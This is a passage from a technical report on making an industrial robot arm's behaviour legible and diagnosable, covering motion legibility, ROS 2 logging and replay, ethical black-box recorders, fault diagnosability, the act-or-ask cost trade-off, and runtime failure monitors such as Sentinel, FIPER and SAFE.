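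The paper also compares the method with two language models that received the same information. Depending on the model and the prompt, their explanations included the changed variable in 6% to 53% of cases. Both were small models run on a single computer and are far behind the best models of late 2026, so we can infer little from these results about what a current model could do. A better argument for the search is that it recalculates the outcome for every reason it gives, and a technician can repeat the calculation.

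### Learned skills inside a readable tree

A tree shows the order of the steps but not what happens within each step. Han and colleagues describe the motion planning beneath their tree as a black box, and a learned skill is even harder to inspect. If a neural network carries out the grasp, the display shows "grasp: Running" in yellow, and the explanation "I grasp in order to pick up bracket" is true, whether the fingers are closing on the bracket or on the edge of the tray.

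The tree is still useful here because it sets limits around the skill. Its builders can require a clear view of the tray before the grasp starts, stop the grasp after five seconds and check the grip switch when it ends. They can also test that branch separately, or replace the learned grasp with a programmed one to see whether the drops stop. If a single learned policy runs the entire task, its builders can do none of this unless they add a way to do it from outside the policy. Checking how a learned skill works internally requires other methods.

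### Predictable and legible movement

A person can know that a robot arm is about to carry a bracket without knowing which way its elbow will swing. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictability, which concerns an observer who knows the goal, from legibility, which is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the movement.

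In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) combined that work with a later paper and set out the formulas in full. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost C represents this expectation, for instance by giving longer or less smooth paths a higher cost. The predictability of a complete path ξ is then

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ]).

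The cheapest path is therefore the most predictable. For legibility, the observer has seen only the part of the path from the start S to the present position Q. The probability that the robot is heading for goal G is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)).

Here V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost from the present position to the goal, and V(S, G) is the lowest cost from the start. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and Z scales the results so that the probabilities of all goals add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching each goal by way of the observed path with the cost of going there directly, and gives a goal a higher probability when the difference is smaller.

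Suppose that the bracket cell has two fixtures, A and B, which are equally likely at first. The best path to either costs 10. The arm has used up a cost of 5, and from its present position it needs at least 6 more to reach A or 8 more to reach B. Going to A this way costs 11, a detour of 1, and going to B costs 13, a detour of 3. The probability of A is

exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.050) ≈ 0.88.

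The two properties can conflict when goals are close together. If the arm had taken the best path to A, it might now need 5 more to reach A and 5.2 to reach B. The probability of A would be only 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. This direct path is more predictable to someone who knows that the arm is going to A, but other people could barely tell which goal it was heading for. Swinging away from B makes the arm's goal clear sooner, but the path is less expected.

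To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time and give more weight to the early part:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt,

where f(t) can be T − t for a movement that lasts T seconds. A planner that maximises this score produces exaggerated curves without any instruction to exaggerate.

The result depends on the choice of C, including its scale. Doubling all the costs in the example raises the probability of A from 0.88 to 0.98, even though the arm's movement is the same. An engineer therefore has to fit the costs to real observers.

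The user study shows how hard that is. The researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects. Some participants rated how well a movement matched the one they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

Overall, the movement with the higher predictability score matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The more legible movement scored 6.75 and the less legible one 5.73 on a measure that rewards early correct answers, where random guessing would give about 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant but small, explaining about 2% of the variation between responses. For HERB, the movement with the higher predictability score did not match expectations any better. The researchers asked five more people how HERB would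 reach for the object and got five different answers, including one from a person who expected it to move one joint at a time.

In a second study, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven levels of exaggeration in a robot's path. People identified the goal sooner as the exaggeration increased, up to a point after which more didn't help. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers of the most extreme path were less confident and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

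For technicians, predictability is usually the better aim. They know the task, or can read it off the tree, and an arm that takes the same direct path every time is easier to work beside. Legibility matters more when people do not know the goal or when the goal changes from cycle to cycle. Legible paths can also pass closer to an obstacle than people would expect, as in one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples. They also found that a goal between two others leaves no room for exaggeration, because a swing to either side makes the arm seem to be heading for a neighbouring goal. This applies to most of the brackets in a full tray.

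*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies legibility to robot arms for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object the user wants. The robot favours movements that would be likely if its inferred goal were right and unlikely if the most similar alternative were right, so the user can see a wrong guess early and correct it. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the robot's guess better and needed less effort to control the arm. A technician who guides a partly automated arm by hand might also benefit, though the studies did not test robot repair.

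*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a learned policy that lets an engineer adjust how legibly a robot moves, but the tests covered only simulated reaching, without human observers. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that the effect of legible movement in a hallway depends on what the robot tries to convey and on whether the person is distracted. Technicians will often be distracted, for example while handling a meter and a cable.

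### Lights, words and projected paths

A robot can also announce its next movement, which is one way to meet the EU requirement to communicate planned actions. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of signal on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. They showed 210 people short videos of the robot turning, passing a pedestrian, crossing a path or starting to move. After each video, participants predicted what the robot would do next by choosing from six answers.

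| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning into a turn | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Spoken words | about 82% |
| Written words | about 88% |

Words ranked first, unsurprisingly, because a robot labelled "TURNING LEFT" leaves little to work out. Without a signal, people did no better than if they had picked one of the six answers at random, yet they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Body movement tripled the number of correct answers but slightly lowered confidence. People's confidence about a robot's next move is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right.

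Combining signals did not make predictions more accurate than spoken or written words alone. Predictions may be less accurate in a factory than in the study, because participants watched edited videos with a large, clearly visible display. In a real cell, noise can drown out speech, and the arm or fixture can block the screen. Lights are easier to notice from a distance, but people have to learn what each colour means.

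Cohen and colleagues mention two other options: projecting the robot's path onto the ground, and showing an arm's planned motion in a head-mounted display. Both could show where the arm will be, which is hard to describe in words. A projector could mark the floor beneath the next movement, and an augmented-reality headset could draw the arm's future positions around the fixture. Cohen and colleagues tested neither option, so their study gives no basis for ranking either against text or lights.

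How much of a robot's path a projector can show in advance depends on how far ahead the controller has computed it. If an arm replays programmed points, the projector can show the whole path for carrying a bracket before the arm moves. If a learned policy computes only the next few movements, the projector can show only those unless another program predicts the rest, and that prediction may be wrong. A behaviour tree can also cancel the move after the projector has drawn it, for example if the arm drops the bracket.

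For the bracket cell, a text display outside the gate and another within sight of the fixture would be a sensible start. They can show text from the tree, such as "Grasping, attempt 2 of 3. Next: lift. If the grip fails: locate again." This text should come from the running program, not from separate messages that someone has to keep up to date. In Cohen and colleagues' study, people who saw two contradictory signals were no less confident than people who saw none, so a technician may not notice that a display is wrong.

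## Recording enough to tell one fault from another

A display at the gate shows what the arm is doing now. A technician who arrives five minutes after a bracket has fallen has to use the log to find out what the arm was doing at the time. The log is the time-stamped record of the robot's sensor readings, decisions and commands. Even a large log can lack the reading needed to tell a leaking air line from an oily bracket.

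### What to log

| Entry | In the bracket cell | A question it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Grip force, wrist force, joint angles, grip switch, camera images | Was the grip already weak before the lift? |
| Beliefs, meaning the software's estimates about its surroundings | Where the software placed the bracket in the tray | Was the image bad, or did the software misread a good one? |
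| Chosen step | "Lift", with the value that each node of the behaviour tree returned | Why did the arm go on to lift? |
| Command | The joint angles and grip force that the controller asked for | Did the controller ask for the wrong thing? |
| Result | The angles and force that the hardware reached, and whether the step succeeded | Did the hardware fail to deliver? |
| Software version | Task program or policy, safety software, settings | Did the drops begin after an update? |

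A log is most useful when it records both the command and the result. If the controller commanded 25 newtons and the fingers delivered 17, the technician should check the air supply. If the controller commanded only 17, somebody has probably changed a setting. For a learned policy, the log should also hold the exact images and instruction given to the network, because nobody can rerun the decision without them.

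### Clocks and replay

The arm, the gripper and the camera often have separate computers, each with its own clock. Suppose the lift starts at 10.000 seconds and the jolt opens a loose air fitting, so the pressure falls at 10.020. If the gripper's clock is 50 milliseconds behind the arm's, the combined log shows the pressure falling at 9.970, before the lift. The technician will search for a leak in an arm at rest and find none. The same error makes the grip calculation wrong, because it needs the force and the acceleration from the same instant.

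The computers should therefore synchronise their clocks over the network, and the log should keep enough information to reveal an error. ROS 2, a widely used collection of open-source robot software, records when a program sent a message and when the recorder received it. A large camera image may arrive noticeably later than a switch signal sent at the same moment.

Programs in ROS 2 exchange messages on named channels called topics. *Rosbag2* records these messages in a file called a bag and can later send them out again in order, with their original timing. A technician can pause the replay, step through it one message at a time, slow it down or jump to the moment of the drop. By default, Rosbag2 replays messages in the order the recorder received them, but the technician can choose the order in which they were sent instead.

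During a replay, the programs should take the time from the recording, and the ROS documentation describes a simulated clock for this purpose. The bracket arm's software reports a failed grasp if the grip switch is still open after one second. If the switch closed after 0.6 seconds and the technician replays the cycle at half speed, 1.2 seconds will pass on an ordinary clock before the switch closes, and the software will report a failure that never happened.

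Replay is well suited to testing perception. After correcting the software that finds brackets, a technician can run it on the images from the failed cycle and see whether it now gives the right position. Replay is much less useful for testing movement, because the recorded images show the view from the old path even if the new software would have sent the arm somewhere else.

Replaying a bag can also be dangerous, because the bag may contain commands as well as sensor readings. ROS 2 can send recorded goals to the program that carries them out, so an arm that is still connected could move. The technician should disconnect the arm or exclude the command topics before starting playback.

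The recorder can fall behind and lose messages. Rosbag2 publishes a count of the messages lost on each topic, once a second by default, and this count belongs in the log too. Without it, a gap in the force readings could mean a broken sensor or an overloaded recorder.

### Full logs and rolling buffers

The bracket arm has seven joints. If the log stores three values for each, such as angle, speed and motor torque, at 8 bytes a value and 1,000 times a second, it grows by

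7 × 3 × 8 × 1,000 = 168,000 bytes per second,

or about 0.6 gigabytes an hour. Two cameras that each produce 5 megabits of compressed video a second add 1.25 megabytes a second, or 4.5 gigabytes an hour. An arm that works around the clock would produce about 122 gigabytes a day and fill a two-terabyte disk in 16 days.

Nearly 90% of that is video. Recording one grip-force signal 1,000 times a second adds only 29 megabytes an hour, about an eightieth of what one camera produces.

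A full log is the safer choice if the plant can afford the storage, because technicians can use it to answer questions that nobody thought of in advance. The alternative is a rolling buffer, which keeps the most recent data and overwrites the rest. An older ROS tool does this "like a dash cam", and its documentation gives limited disk space as the reason. A typical flight recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while the recorder in a car may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020).

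Rosbag2's snapshot mode holds messages in a memory buffer and writes them to disk on request. Thirty seconds from the bracket cell would take up about 43 megabytes. If the power fails before the recorder saves the buffer, the data is lost. The recorder also saves the buffer only when triggered, so if the only trigger is a dropped bracket, the log will contain no grasps that failed once and succeeded on the second attempt, and no ordinary cycles to compare with the bad one.

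A saved recording can also lack facts that a program announces only once, at start-up, which probably include the software version. By the time a bracket falls, those messages have long since left the buffer. According to its changelog, ROS added an option in April 2026 that repeats such messages at the start of each saved file. The same release lets users limit a snapshot by seconds as well as by size, and cap the number of files in a continuous recording.

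The bracket cell can combine the two approaches. It can write joint and force readings to disk continuously and delete the oldest files when space runs out. It can keep the last 30 seconds of video in a buffer and save them after a drop, a failed grasp or a stop. It can also save video of one normal cycle an hour for comparison. The cell can keep a summary of every cycle as well. With 20 values of 8 bytes each and a cycle every ten seconds, the summaries take 1.4 megabytes a day, so a plant could keep them for years and see a slow leak develop. Records required by EU law have their own retention periods.

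### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder. They called it the ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical to run a robot without one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* presents the strongest form of the proposal, which is that the law should require one in all robots and some AI systems.

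*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot disturb the robot. The recorder holds one record that identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, one that gives the number and dates of the stored entries, and a long series of operational entries. Each entry has a date, a time and a checksum, and a separate field holds the robot's own time in case its clock differs from the recorder's. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

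The operational entries have optional fields for commanded and actual motor positions, images, sounds and typed commands. One field holds a code for the robot's decision and the reason for it, if the robot can supply one. If the builders fill in this field, a technician could look up why the arm decided to lift.

The draft would need changes to suit the bracket arm. It suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and images every ten. A lift may take one second, so the arm could drop a bracket between two entries. The draft has no standard field for grip force or weight, although manufacturers can define their own. The robot's version number is optional and appears only in the single identifying record, so the box may not show which entries came before a software update.

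RoboTIPS, the project behind the standard, tested the recorder in staged investigations with volunteers. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* describes an online rehearsal in which the project's researchers interviewed people playing witnesses to a robot accident. In July 2022, two investigators inspected the scene of a mock accident with a care robot, questioned the witnesses and read the logs. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. In June 2023, another team found out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved, in a scenario that included a software virus.

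*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. In the simulation, a volunteer plays a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps the arms lift. The worker scuffles with a colleague and is later hurt when a box falls on him. The recorder stored 12 values once a second, but a minor fault that day kept it from capturing the muscle-sensor data.

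The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that the worker had not pushed his colleague, but the investigators could not be confident without the muscle signals. They had more success with the falling box. Every value in the log dropped to zero when the box fell, so they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it.

A broken recorder could have left the same zeros. The investigators' debriefing therefore led to a recommendation for a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is powered up and working. The bracket cell needs one too, since a grip force of zero could mean open fingers, a dead sensor or a stopped recorder. The investigators also found the data hard to read and wanted graphs or a playback tool.

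These exercises show that outsiders can use such a log, but they are weak evidence of how much it helps. The same project designed the recorder and staged the accidents, and the lead investigator in 2024 was a co-author of the 2020 paper. No second team tried to solve the same case without the log.

### When a log can identify a fault

Engineers can check before an accident whether a log would be good enough to reveal a given fault. A system is diagnosable for that fault if the log always reveals it within a bounded number of events. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, traces this idea to Sampath and colleagues, who introduced it in 1995 for systems whose behavior is a sequence of discrete events.

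To state this exactly, let a run be any sequence of events that the system can produce, and let ℓ(w) be the log that a run w leaves. Some events, including the faults, leave no entry of their own. In the form that *Revisiting delayed strong detectability of discrete-event systems* (2019) gives, a system is diagnosable with respect to a set of faults F if there is a whole number K such that

for every run s that ends in a fault from F, every continuation t of at least K events, and every run w, if ℓ(w) = ℓ(st), then w contains a fault from F.

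Here st means s followed by t. Once K more events have happened, every run that could have produced this log contains the fault, so the technician can be certain that the fault occurred. K counts events, so it sets a time limit only if events keep happening. *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) states that a system is not diagnosable if, however long one waits, some faulty run and some fault-free run can leave the same log.

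If the bracket cell logs only events, a weak grip, a heavy bracket and an oily bracket all produce the same log: locate succeeded, grasp succeeded, lift running, grip switch open, locate running. The table uses the earlier rule that the fingers can carry 2μF and the lift requires m(g + a), where a is still 5 metres per second squared.

| Fault | Fingers can carry | Lift demands | Event log | Grip force | Weight |
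|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking air line | 6.8 N | 7.4 N | Switch opens during lift | **17 N** | 0.5 kg |
| Heavier bracket | 10 N | 10.4 N | Switch opens during lift | 25 N | **0.7 kg** |
| Oil, with μ at 0.14 | 7 N | 7.4 N | Switch opens during lift | 25 N | 0.5 kg |

A technician who logs only the grip force can distinguish the leak from the other two faults, and one who logs only the weight can distinguish the heavy bracket. With both readings, the technician can tell all three faults apart, because oil is the only one that leaves both readings normal.

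The event log may be enough to show that a fault in F has occurred if F contains all three faults, but not if F contains only the leak, because the log cannot rule out the other two. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system "diagnosable" if the observations show that a fault has occurred, and "isolatable" if they also identify its type. Technicians usually need to know the type to choose the repair.

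A leak that has not yet caused a drop is even harder to detect. With a grip of 20 newtons, the fingers can still carry 8 newtons, which is enough for a normal bracket, so the arm can complete thousands of cycles with the same log as a healthy arm. No value of K is large enough to reveal the leak from that log, but a force reading shows it in the next cycle.

A force sensor in the wrist can measure the bracket's weight if the arm lifts slowly for the first centimetre. In all three cases, the grip can hold the bracket when the arm is still, and the bracket slips only when the arm accelerates. The same sensor can also measure the coefficient of friction, μ. If the bracket starts to slip when the fingers are carrying 7 newtons and each finger is pressing with 25 newtons, μ is 7 / (2 × 25), or 0.14.

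A technician needs both readings in one place. If the gripper's computer stores only the force and the arm's computer stores only the weight, the technician can't identify oil from either log alone, but can by combining them if the clocks agree. According to *Runtime Verification*, later researchers studied whether at least one of several separate observers of a system could always make the diagnosis.

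For a large cell, software has to make this check. The 1995 method tracks every state that fits the log so far, and the number of combinations of states can grow exponentially with the number of states. Later methods take polynomial time, which grows far more slowly. *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) describes one that runs a faulty and a normal copy of the system side by side and looks for pairs of runs with the same log.

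The result can be wrong if the list of faults is incomplete. Worn finger pads also reduce friction and would produce the same readings as oil, so a plant that has left them off the list may clean brackets for a week without fixing the problem. The definition also treats each log entry as exact, but real force readings vary from cycle to cycle, so an engineer has to ask how often the data point to the right cause.

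### Measuring what each sensor reveals

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, measured this for faults very similar to those of the bracket arm. They simulated an arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal, caused a known fault in each run and kept the runs that failed. This gave them 2,200 failures of each of three types:

- In grasp failures, the object slipped out during the lift because the grip was weak, the object was heavy or its surface was slippery.
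- In detection failures, the robot could not find the object because something hid it, it was missing, the light was dim or the instruction used an unknown name.
- In placement failures, the container was closed, too full or out of reach.

Pathak and Krishna then trained classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to identify the cause from one sensor's data. A classifier's success shows that the data contain the information, unless it relied on an accident of the experiment. To guard against that, they accepted a score only if it met three conditions. When they scrambled the cause labels and retrained the classifier, its accuracy had to fall to chance. On camera angles and scene appearances absent from the training data, its accuracy could lose no more than a quarter of its margin above chance. The training and test examples had to come from separate simulation runs, so that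 near-copies could not appear in both.

| Failure | Data | Accuracy | Always naming the most common cause | Accuracy from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Force and gripper readings | 0.986 | 0.347 | Not applicable |
| Grasp | Images, best classifier | 0.545 | 0.347 | 0.506 |
| Detection | Images | 0.910 | 0.315 | 0.813 |
| Placement | Images | 0.998 | 0.397 | 0.605 |

A classifier using force data identified the cause of a grasp failure almost every time. It still scored at least 0.95 when trained on mild faults and tested on severe ones, or the reverse. Image classifiers did worse, and more capable ones narrowed the gap only slightly. A video model scored only 0.531.

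The placement score shows why the checks are necessary. One of the three causes moved the container, so the classifier had learned the container's position in the picture. The classifier lost about 65% of its margin above chance when tested from new camera angles, and Pathak and Krishna rejected the score. A plant could make the same mistake if it filmed all its oily brackets on one afternoon, because a classifier might learn to recognise that afternoon's light.

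A high score that passes the checks proves that the information is there, but a low score may only mean that the classifier missed it. Pathak and Krishna also acknowledge that part of the contrast comes from how they designed the simulator. It never draws grip force, mass or friction, while dim light and blocked views of objects naturally show up in its images. Those images also lack cues that a real camera might catch, such as an arm sagging under a load.

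### How six AI models diagnosed the failures

Pathak and Krishna gave the same task to six open vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text and answer in text. Each model received eight images of a failed attempt and chose a cause from a list that included "cannot be determined". With that option available, no model did better than always naming the most common cause.

Much of some models' apparent caution came from the order of the answer options. Pathak and Krishna moved "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning for three models. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type, the share of "cannot be determined" answers fell from between 78% and 100% to between 0% and 6%. After the move, Qwen2.5-VL chose whichever option came second in 33 of 35 grasp failures. It also gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 for every grasp failure, while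 Cosmos-Reason2 always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

Next, the researchers removed the option to refuse and gave the models the force data as ten lines of text. The table shows how many of the 35 grasp failures in the test each model diagnosed correctly. A model that always named the most common cause would get 14 right.

| Model | Right from force text | Right from images | Right from both |
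|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 19 | 11 | 11 |
| InternVL3 | 18 | 11 | 16 |
| Pixtral | 17 | 12 | 16 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 16 | 11 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 10 | 11 | 18 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Four models beat the baseline when given only the force text, but even the best was right only 54% of the time, compared with almost 99% for the classifier. They beat the baseline by two to five correct answers, which is weak evidence about any one model. Pathak and Krishna describe these as the first results above the baseline, but their figures include two earlier ones. On detection failures, using images and without the option to refuse, Pixtral scored 0.417 and Cosmos3-Nano 0.389, against a baseline of 0.306.

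All six models are small, with 7 to 16 billion weights, and the study did not test the leading models of late 2026. The better-supported lesson is that the log needs force data. Without it, even a much better model has to guess the cause from images that may not show it.

### When a robot should act and when it should ask

After a failure, a robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or it can interrupt a person and ask. Pathak and Krishna worked out which is cheaper. They set the cost of the correct repair at 1. A wrong repair costs 10, and the robot then still needs the correct one, for a total of 11. A question costs 3. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost of acting is

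p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

The person's answer is correct with probability 0.80, unhelpful with probability 0.15 and wrong with probability 0.05. After an unhelpful answer the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. The expected cost of asking is therefore

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The two are equal when 11 − 10p = 6 − 1.5p, which gives p = 5 / 8.5, or about 0.59. The robot should ask when p is below that value and act when p is above it.

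| Accuracy of the robot's diagnosis | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 | Ask |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | Act |

The threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for asking a question is 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask. The models mostly did not adjust to these changes. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time, whatever the penalty, and Llama asked in fewer than a third of cases even when the penalty was low.

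The robot can also read its own sensors first, for which Pathak and Krishna set a penalty of 0.5. With the force classifier's accuracy of 0.986, the expected penalty for reading the sensor and then acting would be 0.5 + 11 − 9.86, or about 1.6, far less than for a question. For Qwen2.5-VL, which was right in 18 of 35 cases with both images and force text, it would be about 6.4. With the standard penalty for a question, the total for asking would be 5.5, so Qwen2.5-VL should still ask. If the penalty for a question were 6, the total would be 8.5, and it should read the sensor.

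The answers in the study came from a script that was given the true cause and did not use the wording of the question. Four models reached an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.81 when they asked, close to the script's 0.80. When the answers described the cause indirectly, with phrases such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.77 to 0.48 for Cosmos3-Nano. It fell much less for the other two models.

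A real technician may also know less than the script did, because the cause of a dropped bracket often can't be seen from outside. If the technician's answer is correct 50% of the time, unhelpful 40% and wrong 10%, the cost of asking becomes 9 − 4p and the threshold falls from 0.59 to 0.33. The costs of 1, 10 and 3 are also assumptions, and they don't include the possibility that a wrong repair injures somebody.

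Pathak and Krishna recommend staging failures to measure a robot's diagnostic accuracy before it enters service, and again whenever the model, the surroundings or the costs change. They advise against relying on the model's stated confidence. In the bracket cell, technicians could lower the air pressure, load heavier brackets and oil a few others, then count how often the diagnosis is right. They should also stage combinations, such as a slightly weak grip on a slightly heavy bracket, because each simulated failure had only one cause.

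## Detecting a failure while the robot is working

A log helps a technician after a bracket has fallen. A monitor is software that reads the signals the log records while the robot is running, and raises an alarm when the robot's behaviour departs from what the plant allows or expects. Engineers can write rules for the signals, compare the arm's behaviour with a physical model of the arm, or train the monitor on recordings of earlier attempts at the task.

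### Rules for signals

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about measurements over time. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", and each can have a time limit. For the bracket arm, one rule might be "the wrist force is always below 50 newtons". Another might be "after the fingers begin to close, the grip switch closes within one second".

Software can calculate a robustness score for each rule, which measures how far the signals are from breaking it. If the rule is that a signal x must stay below a limit c, the score at time t is c − x(t). The scores of larger statements follow from those of their parts:

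| Statement | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| A or B | the higher of the two scores |
| always A | the lowest score of A during the period |
| eventually A | the highest score of A during the period |

Suppose the force on a robot's wrist must always stay within a limit of 50 newtons, and the sensor reads 12, 31, 46 and 38 newtons. These readings are 38, 19, 4 and 12 newtons below the limit. The score for an "always" rule is the smallest of these margins, so the arm has kept the rule with a score of 4. If the third reading had been 53, the score would have been −3 and the monitor would have raised an alarm. A technician can also plot the score over several weeks to see whether the margin is shrinking before anything breaks.

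A monitor can combine several signals in one rule, such as 2 × 0.2 × F − m(g + a) > 0, where F is the grip force, m is the part's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and a is the upward acceleration of the lift. For a 0.6-kilogram bracket gripped with 20 newtons, the left side is −0.9 newtons, which means the grip is too weak for the lift. Separate alarms on each signal miss this combination. If the arm lifts the bracket slowly for the first centimetre and weighs it, the monitor can raise the alarm before the fast part of the lift. The rule assumes a friction coefficient of 0.2, so it can't detect when oil has reduced the friction.

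Scores in different units need scaling before they can be combined, because 4 newtons and 2 millimetres can't be compared directly. Dividing each margin by its limit puts them on the same scale, so a margin of 4 newtons on a 50-newton limit becomes 0.08. Time limits also affect how soon the monitor can raise an alarm. It can report a force above 50 newtons at once, but it has to wait the full second before reporting that the grip switch never closed.

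A written rule is useful because its alarm shows which signal crossed which limit. However, somebody has to think of the failure beforehand and define it using signals that the robot records.

### Comparing the arm with a physical model

A physical model predicts what the sensors should read if the arm is healthy and touching nothing unexpected. The difference between the measured and predicted values is the residual. Collision detection from motor torque, the turning force at each joint, is a common use. The expected torques are

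τ_expected = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) + τ_friction,

where q holds the joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their speeds and accelerations. M describes the arm's inertia, the C term covers forces that arise because the joints move together, and G is the torque needed to hold the arm up against gravity. The residual is

r = τ_measured − τ_expected.

Suppose the model predicts 35 newton-metres at one joint and the motor delivers 42. The residual is 7 newton-metres, so a monitor with a threshold of 5 newton-metres would raise an alarm. If the arm is pushing at a right angle against something 0.7 metres from the joint, the contact force is 7 / 0.7, or 10 newtons.

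The same calculation can reveal a dropped bracket, but only with a lower threshold. A 0.5-kilogram bracket held 0.8 metres out from the shoulder joint adds 0.5 × 9.8 × 0.8 = 3.9 newton-metres of torque. If the model includes the bracket and it falls, the residual changes by that amount, which is below the threshold of 5. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch the drop, but stiff grease on a cold morning might also produce a residual of 3.

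Random noise limits how low the threshold can go. If the residual's noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre, 0.27% of readings will be more than 3 newton-metres from zero. With the threshold set there, a monitor taking 1,000 readings a second will raise nearly three false alarms every second. If it waits for three such readings in a row, and the noise in each reading is independent, false alarms fall to about one every 14 hours, but detection takes two milliseconds longer.

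Real errors are rarely independent, because a wrong friction estimate persists throughout a movement. Engineers therefore usually set the threshold from recorded good cycles and may raise it for fast movements. Many systems compare the arm's momentum rather than its acceleration, because calculating acceleration from joint angles amplifies noise.

A model of this kind works whether the arm replays programmed points or runs on a learned policy, because it predicts the torque for whatever movement the arm makes. For the same reason, comparing predicted and measured torque doesn't show whether the movement is the right one for the task. If the arm smoothly carries a bracket to the wrong fixture, the two will still match.

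### What FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE measure

A learned policy can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance, even when every torque matches its prediction, so researchers have built monitors that look for signs of trouble in the policy itself. Many policies compute a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then compute a new sequence from the latest images. Each new sequence overlaps with the previous one, and the monitors can use this overlap.

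*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor called Sentinel. One of its two parts measures whether successive plans agree on the steps they share. If one plan covers steps 0 to 7 and the next covers steps 4 to 11, it compares them on steps 4 to 7. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right is probably about to fail. Since a policy may have several good options, Sentinel samples many plans each time, compares them statistically with the previous set, and adds up the differences over the run.

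A policy can also follow a bad plan consistently, for instance by standing still. Sentinel's other part therefore gives a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is making progress. The researchers used GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to answer. That is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow for a slipping bracket. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check caught eight of ten failures and the video check caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs.

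*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images and uncertain plans at the same time. To measure unfamiliarity, it uses a neural network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to copy the first one's outputs on successful runs. The copy is less accurate for unfamiliar scenes, so the gap between the two outputs serves as a score. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many plans and calculates their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Plans score low if they fall into two tight groups, such as left and right, and high if they spread in all directions. FIPER adds up each score over a short recent period and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high, because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene.

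*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that reads signals inside a vision-language-action model and turns them into one failure score. Its developers trained it on both successful and failed runs, then tested it on tasks it had not been trained on. On these new tasks, one version scored a failed run higher than a successful one 78% of the time, averaged over four simulated tests, compared with 50% for guessing. The network adds less than a millisecond to each calculation.

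| Monitor | Recordings it needs | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, plan consistency | Successful runs | A steady plan to put the bracket in the wrong fixture |
| Sentinel, video check | None, but it needs a description of the task | A slip that is over before the answer arrives |
| FIPER | Successful runs | A confident mistake in a familiar scene |
| SAFE | Successful and failed runs | A kind of failure unlike those in its training |

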